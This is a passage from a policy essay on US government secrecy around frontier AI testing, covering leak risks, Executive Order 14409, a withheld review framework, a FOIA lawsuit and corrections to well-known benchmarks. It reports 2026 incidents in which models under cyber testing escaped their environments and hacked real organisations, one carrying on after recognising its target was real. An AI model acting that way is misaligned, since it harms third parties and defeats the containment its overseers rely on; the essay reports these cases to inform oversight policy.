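This is a large improvement, but twenty people without clearances would do slightly better, at 18 per cent. Clearance is mostly a way of choosing readers, and it works best when there are few of them. TRAINS aims, among other things, to distribute findings to partners in the national security community, which is sensible but adds readers. Agencies can limit the damage by splitting up the material so that an official who needs a score never sees the prompts.

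Secure agencies sometimes lose dangerous material. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that security researchers traced to the National Security Agency. In May 2017 other attackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, malicious software that locked hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. The tools were the kind of material premise 3 is about, and the agency that lost them has far more money and experience than CAISI. One case doesn't show how often such leaks happen, and the agency may have kept thousands of other secrets, but this leak did a lot of harm.

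### Tests that reached real companies

A venue for testing AI also has to contain the model. In 2026 several developers found that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations. OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models had escaped their test environment by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In the cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google, the test environment had an internet connection that it was not supposed to have.

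Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular, the contractor whose test environment Anthropic was using, had left the connection open after a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models mostly assumed that what they found was part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped.

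Meta's case also involved a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and Fortune (2026) names Irregular as the company that let the model reach the internet. Irregular also ran Google's tests. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, one of the targets had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise, as in one of Anthropic's cases. One contractor's set-up therefore put several competing developers at risk, and a government hub that tested everyone's models would be open to the same kind of mistake affecting many developers.

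Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, although it had connected the models to the internet on purpose. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI had run a hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also switched off some of the models' safety filters, which is normal in tests of this kind.

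The four testers differed in how quickly the public found out.

| Tester | Knew by | Public on | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | Its own post |
| AISI (UK) | 28 July | 4 August | Its own post |
| Meta | Late July | 5 August | Press report, which Meta confirmed |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | Press report, which Google confirmed |

The dates for Meta and Google rest on a statement by Irregular, which says it told all the affected developers in late July. Google's incident had happened in May, and Anthropic's earliest in April. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to make an announcement because, it said, its safety checks had worked as intended. Google did notify the authorities. None of the organisations in Anthropic's cases had noticed anything,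 so those best placed to complain did not know they had reason to.

Anthropic, Meta and Google were running company tests with a contractor, and AISI was running a routine evaluation on its research systems. None of these tests took place in a cleared American venue, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about one. A classified network is normally cut off from the internet, which makes this mistake much harder to make, but Anthropic also believed that its tests were cut off. Clearances would have made no difference, because they vet people and nobody in these cases was disloyal.

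Isolation can also make some autonomy and hacking tests less accurate. An agent that can't look anything up may fail at a task it would manage easily online, which is another way to get a false negative. AISI presumably gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it, and Anthropic asks in its post how testers should weigh that realism against the danger.

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, issued ten voluntary practices for anyone who trains or tests AI agents. According to the National Law Review's summary, testers should expect agents to find misconfigurations often. They should use machines that they discard after one run, allow connections only to listed addresses, and plant "canaries", which are traps that raise an alarm if an agent strays. After an incident, they should confirm that the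 stronger controls would have caught it before they resume testing. This is all ordinary engineering, and a university or contractor with enough money could do it as well as a cleared laboratory.

The practices also ask testers to notify the organisations they have harmed and to report incidents and near misses to the government. A classified programme could not notify those organisations without revealing something about a secret test. It would also face less press scrutiny, which exposed the Meta and Google cases, because a cleared official who talks to a reporter may be committing a crime.

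This makes premise 3 hard to check from outside. A venue might have a 20 per cent chance of a serious leak every year. If every leak became public, there would be a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of hearing of none in three years. If only one leak in ten became public, the chance would be 94 per cent (0.98³), so three years without a reported leak would be almost no evidence that the venue was safe. The venue's design is better evidence, including how many people can read each file, whether copies exist elsewhere and whether the network is connected to anything outside. A government could publish most of that without revealing any test questions.

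## What the US review of frontier models keeps secret, and who can check it

The US government has published little about how it reviews frontier models, and since August 2026 it has withheld the rules of the review as well as the tests. Some of the withheld material, though probably not much, could help an attacker.

### Five things a review can hide

Suppose an agency uses the library test to decide which models need special handling. The test contents are the practice networks, the answer keys and the elicitation method. The criteria are the abilities the agency looks for, such as breaking into a network without human help, and the evidence it accepts. The threshold is ten networks out of twenty. The results are the model's score of twelve and the agency's verdict. The rules of the process cover what happens outside the test, including who gives the verdict, how long they may take, who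 may use the model in the meantime and how the developer can object.

The agency could publish any part of the review and keep the rest secret. The answer keys might show an attacker how to break into a real system, but the rules would only describe how an office works.

Secrets also differ in whether outsiders know that they exist. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the American law professor David Pozen calls a secret shallow when the public knows what kind of thing officials are keeping from it, and deep when a small group of officials also hides the secret's existence. Most secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. If the agency announces that it has tested a model but withholds the score, journalists can ask for the score and a court can rule on the refusal. Journalists would not know to ask if the agency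 had also kept the test secret.

### What Trump ordered

In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to do two jobs, in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department. The exact wording, published in the Federal Register, matters because much of the later argument is about how much of the review he meant to be secret.

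Under section 3(a), the agencies develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at advanced hacking, and they set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Under section 3(b), they design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners". These organisations get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

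The 30 days end at the planned release to trusted partners, although press reports often say they end at the public release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week restricted release, according to De Mooy. If partners had a covered model to themselves for that long, the public could wait 44 days after the government first got access.

Trump asked for less secrecy than the strong version of the argument for closed venues would require. The benchmark covers only hacking ability, not biology or autonomy, and he neither made the framework secret nor required anyone to publish it. Under a standard closing clause, the order gives nobody a right to enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose model the government kept for 40 days could not sue over the 30-day limit.

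Section 3(a) of the order is unclear about what the NSA director decides. After the passage on the threshold, it has him make "such a determination". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) takes this to mean that he decides which models are covered, which is the usual reading. Read literally, it means that he decides where to put the threshold, since that is the only determination mentioned up to that point. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, thought that the director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order also leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. An implementing document would normally settle such questions, but here that document is the framework that the White House withheld.

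It is also debatable how voluntary the review is. Ten days after the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the bureau lifted the last of its controls on 30 June. According to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by the non-profit Protect Democracy, the government had never before used this export-control power on access to an AI model. Section 3(c) leaves such powers in place. Other developers may reasonably have concluded that declining the review was risky.

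### The publication halt

CAISI used to publish some of its results, but a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to stop. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account, the instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but did not explain the halt.

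In Pozen's terms, the halt was a fairly deep secret until someone told the Journal about it. Without that leak, outsiders might have assumed that CAISI was having a quiet few months. The halt probably did not break any agreement, because CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI made no provision for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials had been free to choose whether to publish.

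Information hazards do not explain the halt very well. CAISI stopped reporting on particular models, while its parent agency, NIST, kept publishing advice on how to test them, such as the practices for AI agents it issued with the NSA and CISA in October. This advice was too general to be dangerous, but models' test scores usually are not dangerous either. It seems more likely that officials did not want one agency announcing conclusions while others were still building the new process. That would have been a reasonable motive until August, when the White House declared the framework finished. Three months later, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

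Budd (2026) objected early, writing on 26 June to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to ask them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two agencies to work together. His main example was CAISI's work on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which CAISI had published, warning American businesses about security flaws. He also argued that open findings help other researchers and benchmark developers.

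The letter shows that people besides the president's opponents objected to the halt. But anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and test them, so CAISI's report probably added little to what attackers could learn. A score for an unreleased American model would reveal something new. Budd's example is therefore good evidence for publishing results on released models, but weaker evidence for doing so while a model is still in development.

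### The withheld framework

The White House reviewed the framework with companies on 4 August. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. Axios reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed on those meetings and talked to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two terms. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access, and log everyone who used it. Several officials would take part in the review,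 rather than a single office. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

Some of this is hard to reconcile with the order. The order ties coverage to hacking ability, whereas "national security risks" could include biological weapons and much else. It also has the NSA director make the determination, and it is unclear how the other reviewers affect his decision. These may only be differences between a careful text and a hurried description of it, but outsiders cannot compare the two.

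The most important reported rule is the exclusion of open models, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. People who want to misuse such a model can often remove its safeguards. According to Axios, the framework also explicitly places no restriction on open models after their release. There may be good reasons for the exclusion, such as sparing small developers the expense of a security review. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they might include open models later. The exclusion is a policy choice, and disclosing it reveals no hacking method. Without the leaks, nobody outside the meetings could have argued about it.

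### The lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent four agencies a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. It asked for the text of the framework, the participants, the terms on which they took part and the legal basis. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order had called for. The White House launched GOLD EAGLE in July so that companies and agencies could coordinate on finding and repairing software flaws. Protect Democracy did not ask for the classified benchmark or the thresholds.

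The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. About two weeks later the government sent a first batch of 132 pages. The AI researcher Gary Marcus describes them as almost entirely redacted in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). He learned little from them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer had been in the conversation.

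The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the government declined to produce the main documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The government's letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), on a little-known website, summarises the letter and the index, both of which Protect Democracy has posted. The government withheld all 30 records, a total of 60 pages.

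The framework is a seven-page file dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions: national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice. The security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Under the classification rules that President Obama issued in 2009, the standard is "exceptionally grave damage" for top secret and "serious damage" for secret, so "grave damage" matches neither. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark on 3 August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, and with the briefing for a roomful of companies the next day.

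There are innocent explanations: officials may have briefed the companies only on unclassified passages, or classified the document later. Obama's rules allowed officials to classify a document after a FOIA request, but only one document at a time and with a senior official involved. The privilege for deliberations is also questionable, because it mainly protects discussion before a decision, and the White House had called the framework complete. But Mitchell's sources said the framework would keep changing, and Forlini wrote that the companies reviewed a draft.

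Another 28 records, totalling 46 pages, are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists. Its description of the records still reveals that officials sent the messages between 25 June and 17 September, about one every three days. The earliest is from more than a month before the framework existed, so the government was approving partners before it had finished the rules.

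The government also withheld the remaining record, a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security dated 24 May. It is the only record the government identified as dealing with the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. No record in the index is described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

The index made several deep secrets shallower, since outsiders now know that a seven-page framework exists and can argue about particular exemptions. But the refusal came 84 days after the request, nearly as long as three 30-day reviews. Protect Democracy had warned that the records would lose their value as new models passed through the process. By early November there was no sign of a court ruling on the exemptions.

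### Five questions about the rules

De Mooy published her proposals the day after the August meeting. She distinguishes a governance process from a "reservation of discretion", in which relationships and politics may determine the outcome. As a test, she suggests five questions that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer.

| Question | What De Mooy wants | What the public knew in early November |
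|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Unclassified categories of ability, a standard of evidence and an account of how the NSA director decides | The leaked definition, with its main terms undefined |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, then release by default | "Up to 30 days", with no known rule for what follows |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | About 100 organisations by De Mooy's count in August, with no criteria |
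| How can a developer challenge a decision? | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority | No known procedure |
| What will the public learn? | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | No regular reports |

De Mooy would still let the government classify its tests and particular technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. To keep a model off the market after the deadline, officials would have to cite a legal authority and give their reasons.

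Release by default is the most contestable item. A developer could hand over a crippled version on the first day and the working model on the twenty-fifth, leaving testers five days for elicitation. De Mooy notes that nobody has defined when the review period starts. Starting it only when testers have full access would remove most of the problem. That rule would also have to be public so that developers could tell whether officials were applying it fairly.

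### Who can find out what

Members of Congress have the best chance of seeing the classified parts, because committees can hold closed hearings and receive classified briefings. But Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the rules, and Budd learned of the publication halt from the newspaper report he cites. Congress can also withhold money or refuse to pass a law. Companies that share information through GOLD EAGLE rely on a 2015 law to shield them from liability, which was due to lapse on 30 September, so members had to consider renewing it without knowing the programme's terms. In October the government cited the same law as one of its reasons for withholding the framework.

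Courts have more power over the documents than over the tests. In a FOIA case, a judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the release of any part that no exemption covers. Judges usually give considerable weight to officials' views on national security, but the government's claim that it cannot release any part of the 60 pages is extreme. Even if Protect Democracy wins, the judge will not decide whether the NSA's threshold is sensible, and nobody has asked for the benchmark. Developers have little chance of challenging the threshold in court themselves, because the order gives them no enforceable rights.

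Outside auditors examine the developers rather than the government's benchmark. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, several large developers promised to hire third parties to check their internal controls and to have a board committee review the reports, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Associated Press reports that developers can limit the access of the firms that evaluate their safety practices, or stop using them. The government has its own auditors, such as inspectors general, who can employ people with clearances and could in principle examine the benchmark. De Mooy wants to require reviewers who fail to report to notify an inspector general or Congress. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a further check, in which federally funded research centres would assess the benchmark.

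Developers who take part in the review know more about it than anyone else outside government. They have seen the framework and can learn their own results if officials think it appropriate. Some of Mitchell's sources still felt that officials had given companies little guidance on how the process would work. Theresa Payton, who was chief information officer in George W. Bush's White House, told her that nobody really understood what would get a model into trouble.

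Developers outside the process know much less. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials left most open-source developers out of the preview. Unlike its largest competitors, a company building its first model near the frontier cannot tell whether to plan for a month's delay.

Secret rules also make favouritism hard to prove or disprove. According to Gizmodo, the administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". If the government now held back one of Anthropic's models for a good security reason, many people would suspect revenge, and officials would have no published standard to point to. Writing on behalf of Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that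 this history is a reason not to assume the government is acting in good faith.

The press has uncovered most of what the public knows about the rules, the halt and the staffing of the testing centre. Reporters rely almost entirely on unnamed sources, who sometimes have their own motives for talking, and the accounts don't always agree. Someone who sat through a meeting can tell a reporter that a rule excludes open models. Finding out whether the NSA's testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities would be much harder, because it takes a technically competent source who has seen the classified work and will risk prosecution.

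Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story in The Information, reports a plan to move three senior officials of the testing centre, now called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political appointees might change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

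When CAISI published its reports, officials could soften a finding only before publication, and outsiders could compare the report with their own tests of the same model. If the centre reports only to the White House, almost nobody would notice a softened finding. The evidence does not show that anyone has softened one.

### The officials' side

Officials have not made a full public case for the secrecy. According to Mitchell, its defenders cite national security and say the framework is still changing. National security is a good reason to protect the benchmark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told her there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

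The text's continuing changes are a weaker reason for secrecy, since NIST regularly publishes drafts and revises them. Officials may fear that companies will plan around an early version and complain when it changes. That worry is fair for the first few weeks, but a date and version number on each draft would mostly solve it.

Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy by arguing that the government does not have much to hide yet. He compares AI to aviation in the 1920s, when flying was still decades of regulation and scientific progress away from being safe. He says private companies know more about AI safety than the government does, so the review is mainly meant to give officials a head start on what is coming. That could help with offensive and defensive hacking, which a government would want to keep private anyway.

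He may well be right, because a seven-page framework with undefined terms does not look like the summary of an elaborate secret method. If so, the hazard argument for withholding the rules is undermined, since there is no such method for an attacker to learn. Publication might show foreign governments that American testing is immature, but this signalling hazard is small because newspapers have already reported that the testing centre gets $10 million a year.

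His argument supports early access better than it supports secrecy. Officials could have their 30 days with a model, warn the operators of power stations and hospitals, and still publish a page explaining who does what.

### Which of the five secrets a hazard could justify

Information hazards could clearly justify hiding any unrepaired flaws, copies of real networks and strong elicitation methods in the tests. Trump's decision to classify the benchmark is therefore easy to defend, as long as officials still describe in general terms how hard the testers tried.

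Most of the criteria are harmless to publish. An attacker gains no new ability from learning that the government looks for models that can take over a company network without help. A criterion that named a weak point, such as one type of controller used in water plants, could help an attacker, but officials could move that detail into the classified benchmark.

The hazard argument is also weak as a reason to keep thresholds secret. Governments have published thresholds before, though for computing power rather than hacking skill. De Mooy puts the previous federal threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the figure in the European Union's AI Act. Developers might tune their models to a known capability threshold, which is a reason to keep the exact number from them at least until the agency retires the test. That concern is separate from what an attacker could learn.

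The hazard of publishing evaluation results fades with time. A report that an unreleased model can break into most corporate networks might tell thieves which developer to steal from, but once the model is on sale, a summary score adds little to that risk. The government could publish each result when the developer releases the model and withhold details of any flaw that hasn't been fixed. An indefinite halt on all reports goes well beyond what is needed to limit the hazard.

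Publishing the rules of the process would create almost no hazard. Possible exceptions are the exact security arrangements for stored models and the names of trusted partners, since a thief might look for the partner with the worst security. Officials could leave out both and still publish how they choose partners, how many there are in each industry, how long a review lasts and who makes the decision. Attorney-client privilege may justify keeping the government's legal advice about its own powers confidential, but that advice would not help an attacker break into a computer.

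## What is lost when outside researchers cannot review the tests

The hazard argument justifies hiding some test contents, but when fewer people can check a test, more of its mistakes go uncorrected. Premise 5, that the harm avoided outweighs what is lost through secrecy, therefore depends partly on how many mistakes tests contain and who would have found them.

### How a test goes wrong

Suppose the tester in the library example copied the hidden line wrongly into the answer key for three of the twelve networks that the model solved. The model returns the right line for each, but the scoring program marks all three wrong, so the score falls from twelve to nine, just under the threshold. Nobody looking at the result would see anything strange.

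Weak elicitation can do more damage than contamination, as when testing through the chat window gave a score of three. Contamination mostly inflates scores, but it can also indirectly cause a false negative. Once people know a test has leaked, a developer can dismiss a high score as memorisation, and officials may accept that explanation even when the ability is real.

Then there are the statistics. If the model's true success rate on a network is 60 per cent, bad luck will still leave it short of the required five successes in ten about one time in six. The rule itself may be a bigger problem. A model that gets into a network three times in ten counts as failing, but an attacker who can make ten attempts would get in at least once with probability

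1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.

The tester may have a good reason for her rule, for instance that real defenders would notice the failed attempts, but outside researchers can't ask her about a rule they have never seen.

False negatives matter most because they are the least likely to be corrected. A false alarm delays the model's release and costs the developer money, so its staff will look hard for the tester's mistake. When a test misses a danger, the developer is relieved and the agency moves on to the next model. The first person to discover the error may be an attacker, and if the developer has published the model's weights, it can't take them back.

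### Five reviewers and fifty

Suppose that a test contains a flaw and that each reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

which is 23 per cent for five reviewers and 92 per cent for fifty. A small cleared panel might have five members, and fifty careful readers is a plausible number for a popular public test.

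Independence is a strong assumption, because reviewers often have similar training, use the same tools and read one another's comments. Suppose that nobody with the usual training notices half of all flaws, and that each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of finding any of the others, so that the average chance is still 5 per cent. Five reviewers now find about 20 per cent of the flaws, nearly as many as before, but fifty find only 50 per cent, and five hundred would do no better. Shared blind spots therefore remove more than half of the crowd's advantage over the small panel. Adding one person with different training, such as someone who defends hospital networks, may help either group more than adding twenty machine-learning researchers.

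The 5 per cent figure may also be too low for the cleared panel, whose members might spend weeks on the test with full access. If each member had a 40 per cent chance of finding the flaw, a panel of five would find it 92 per cent of the time, as often as the fifty reviewers would at 5 per cent each. Most people who could read a public test never will, and an outsider who finds a flaw might keep quiet and use it to raise his own model's score.

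### Four corrections in 2026

The formula can't show which of these effects is larger in practice. Evidence from AI testing is limited, but in 2026 the owners of several well-known tests corrected them or withdrew support for them.

| Test | What outsiders could see | What was wrong | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | All tasks and solutions | Faults in 59.4 per cent of 138 audited tasks, and answers in training data | OpenAI, which created this version |
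| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 731 public tasks | About 30 per cent of tasks broken | Outsiders, then OpenAI |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | Twelve problems | Errors in 42 per cent of problems | Epoch AI, which runs it |
| METR's time horizons (autonomy) | Code, results and about 15 per cent of tasks | A fitting mistake, whose repair cut some figures by up to 20 per cent | METR has not said |

None of these tests requires a model to do anything hazardous. But a hacking test is built much like a coding test and can fail in the same ways.

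SWE-bench Verified draws on real bug reports from open-source software. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 older problems, and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that OpenAI had to examine the evaluations themselves to avoid underestimating or overestimating a model in important risk categories.

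The 2024 review of SWE-bench Verified was a good idea, but it missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, the company audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, with at least six engineers on each. The audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent), which is at least 16 per cent of the whole set. Some tests rejected any fix that did not use a particular function name, which the problem description never mentioned. In another case the description covered one bug while the tests checked for three. All 82 problems had passed a check by three independent reviewers in 2024. A likely reason is that such faults are hard to see until a capable model keeps failing a task it should be able to solve.

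OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. All of them could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Openness caused much of this contamination, since the problems came from public code that developers train on. Anyone could have read the tests, yet the scale of their faults did not come to light for about 18 months. Because the problems were public, OpenAI could name individual ones, and outsiders could then confirm the faults.

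OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* disputed this recommendation. One reader reported auditing the whole set, finding 15 to 24 per cent of the cases unsolvable, and getting no reply from the maintainers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from projects' records of past changes.

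In July OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken.

The reader's lower figure is closer to OpenAI's results than it seems, because he counted only unsolvable cases, while OpenAI also counted tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Without those lax tests, OpenAI's agents flagged about 23 per cent of the set and its engineers about 25 per cent. One unpaid outsider had come close to the result of a large audit, but his findings did not get the flaws fixed, and the problem became hard to ignore only when a prominent company raised it.

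FrontierMath is more like a secret test, because the research group Epoch AI keeps all but twelve of its hard mathematics problems private. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives an original estimate that 7 per cent of the problems were erroneous. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then went through the set, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that 135 of the 350 problems were corrected and 12 removed, or 42 per cent in total. Some of the corrections may be minor, so this figure is not strictly comparable with the original 7 per cent. The share flagged with fatal errors is a closer comparison, and it is almost five times the original estimate.

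If a third of the answer keys in the library test were wrong in the same way, a model that could solve twelve networks would score about eight. Epoch AI had already encountered a smaller version of this problem. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that faults in two problems had kept several models from getting credit for correct solutions. On a set of about fifty, two problems make up about four percentage points of the score. Epoch AI found the faults while running the test on a new model, much as OpenAI's strongest clue was a model's repeated failures.

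OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a largely private test, and had access to every problem in the first three tiers and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. This access did not keep the error rate down, and a company whose models take the test is an awkward reviewer. The case shows that a largely private test can contain many more errors than its owner thinks, and that the owner can find them without publishing the problems. Publishing them would have let more mathematicians check them, but it would also have spoiled the test.

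METR keeps most of its tasks private but publishes its code and results. It estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model has an 82 per cent chance of succeeding at a one-hour task and a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at a 24-hour one.

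Until March 2026, METR's fitting program also penalised large values of β, which made every curve too flat. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this raised the 50 per cent horizons of strong models and lowered the 80 per cent horizons of nearly all models. METR removed the effect on 3 March and recorded the change in its public log, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has not said whether staff or an outsider noticed the mistake, so the correction is not evidence for or against openness.

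Publishing the data did bring useful criticism, though, of a kind that few government tests receive in public. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outsider refitted the data with four different growth curves and found that they explained the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR's researchers replied in the comments, pointing out older data that the outsider had not used and correcting a misreading of their 80 per cent figure. The outsider accepted the correction and refitted the curves with the older data. A statistician who works with METR then corrected his own comparison after another reader found an error in it.

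Outsiders also looked for contamination. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic used the public code to identify 35 of the 46 families of related tasks in an earlier version of the test. Eleven of them had public solutions, and in ten more the tasks were public. METR later scored models on its private tasks alone, which is a way to check for contamination. Most 50 per cent horizons moved by no more than a tenth, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the model is unusually good at the kind of work in a few of them. That is plausible, but it is uncomfortable that so few tasks can affect the result so much.

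The larger weakness in METR's figures is that they rest on little data. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. In METR (2026), a METR researcher put the usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction and admitted having no idea whether one Claude model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A 20 per cent correction is small by comparison. An agency that announced only whether a model was above or below a threshold would hide this uncertainty.

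The owners found most of the errors in the four cases, largely with paid experts and increasingly with AI agents, so openness deserves less credit than its supporters might hope. OpenAI thinks flaws are now easier to detect because models can inspect prompts, tests and failed attempts in bulk. A cleared agency could run the same kind of audit on a classified network, so less is lost through secrecy than two years ago. The agency could still miss errors because of shared blind spots, particularly if one model wrote the tests and another copy of it checked them. Epoch AI and METR also publish figures under their own names and expect strangers to argue with them, while an agency that never publishes a score is under much less pressure to recheck it.

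### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's last prominent report before the publication halt, an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published on 1 May 2026, shows in more detail what outsiders can do with a government test. CAISI (2026) concluded that the open model was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and lagged the American frontier by about eight months.

CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and chose them before it saw the results. To check that it had set up DeepSeek's model properly, it first reproduced the score that DeepSeek reported on one science test. It then used item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. The gap between the two scores determines the model's chance of success, and on CAISI's scale 200 extra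 points triple the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task where DeepSeek's model had a 50 per cent chance of success, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. One was a set of abstract puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation shows to only a few outside parties. The other was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language.

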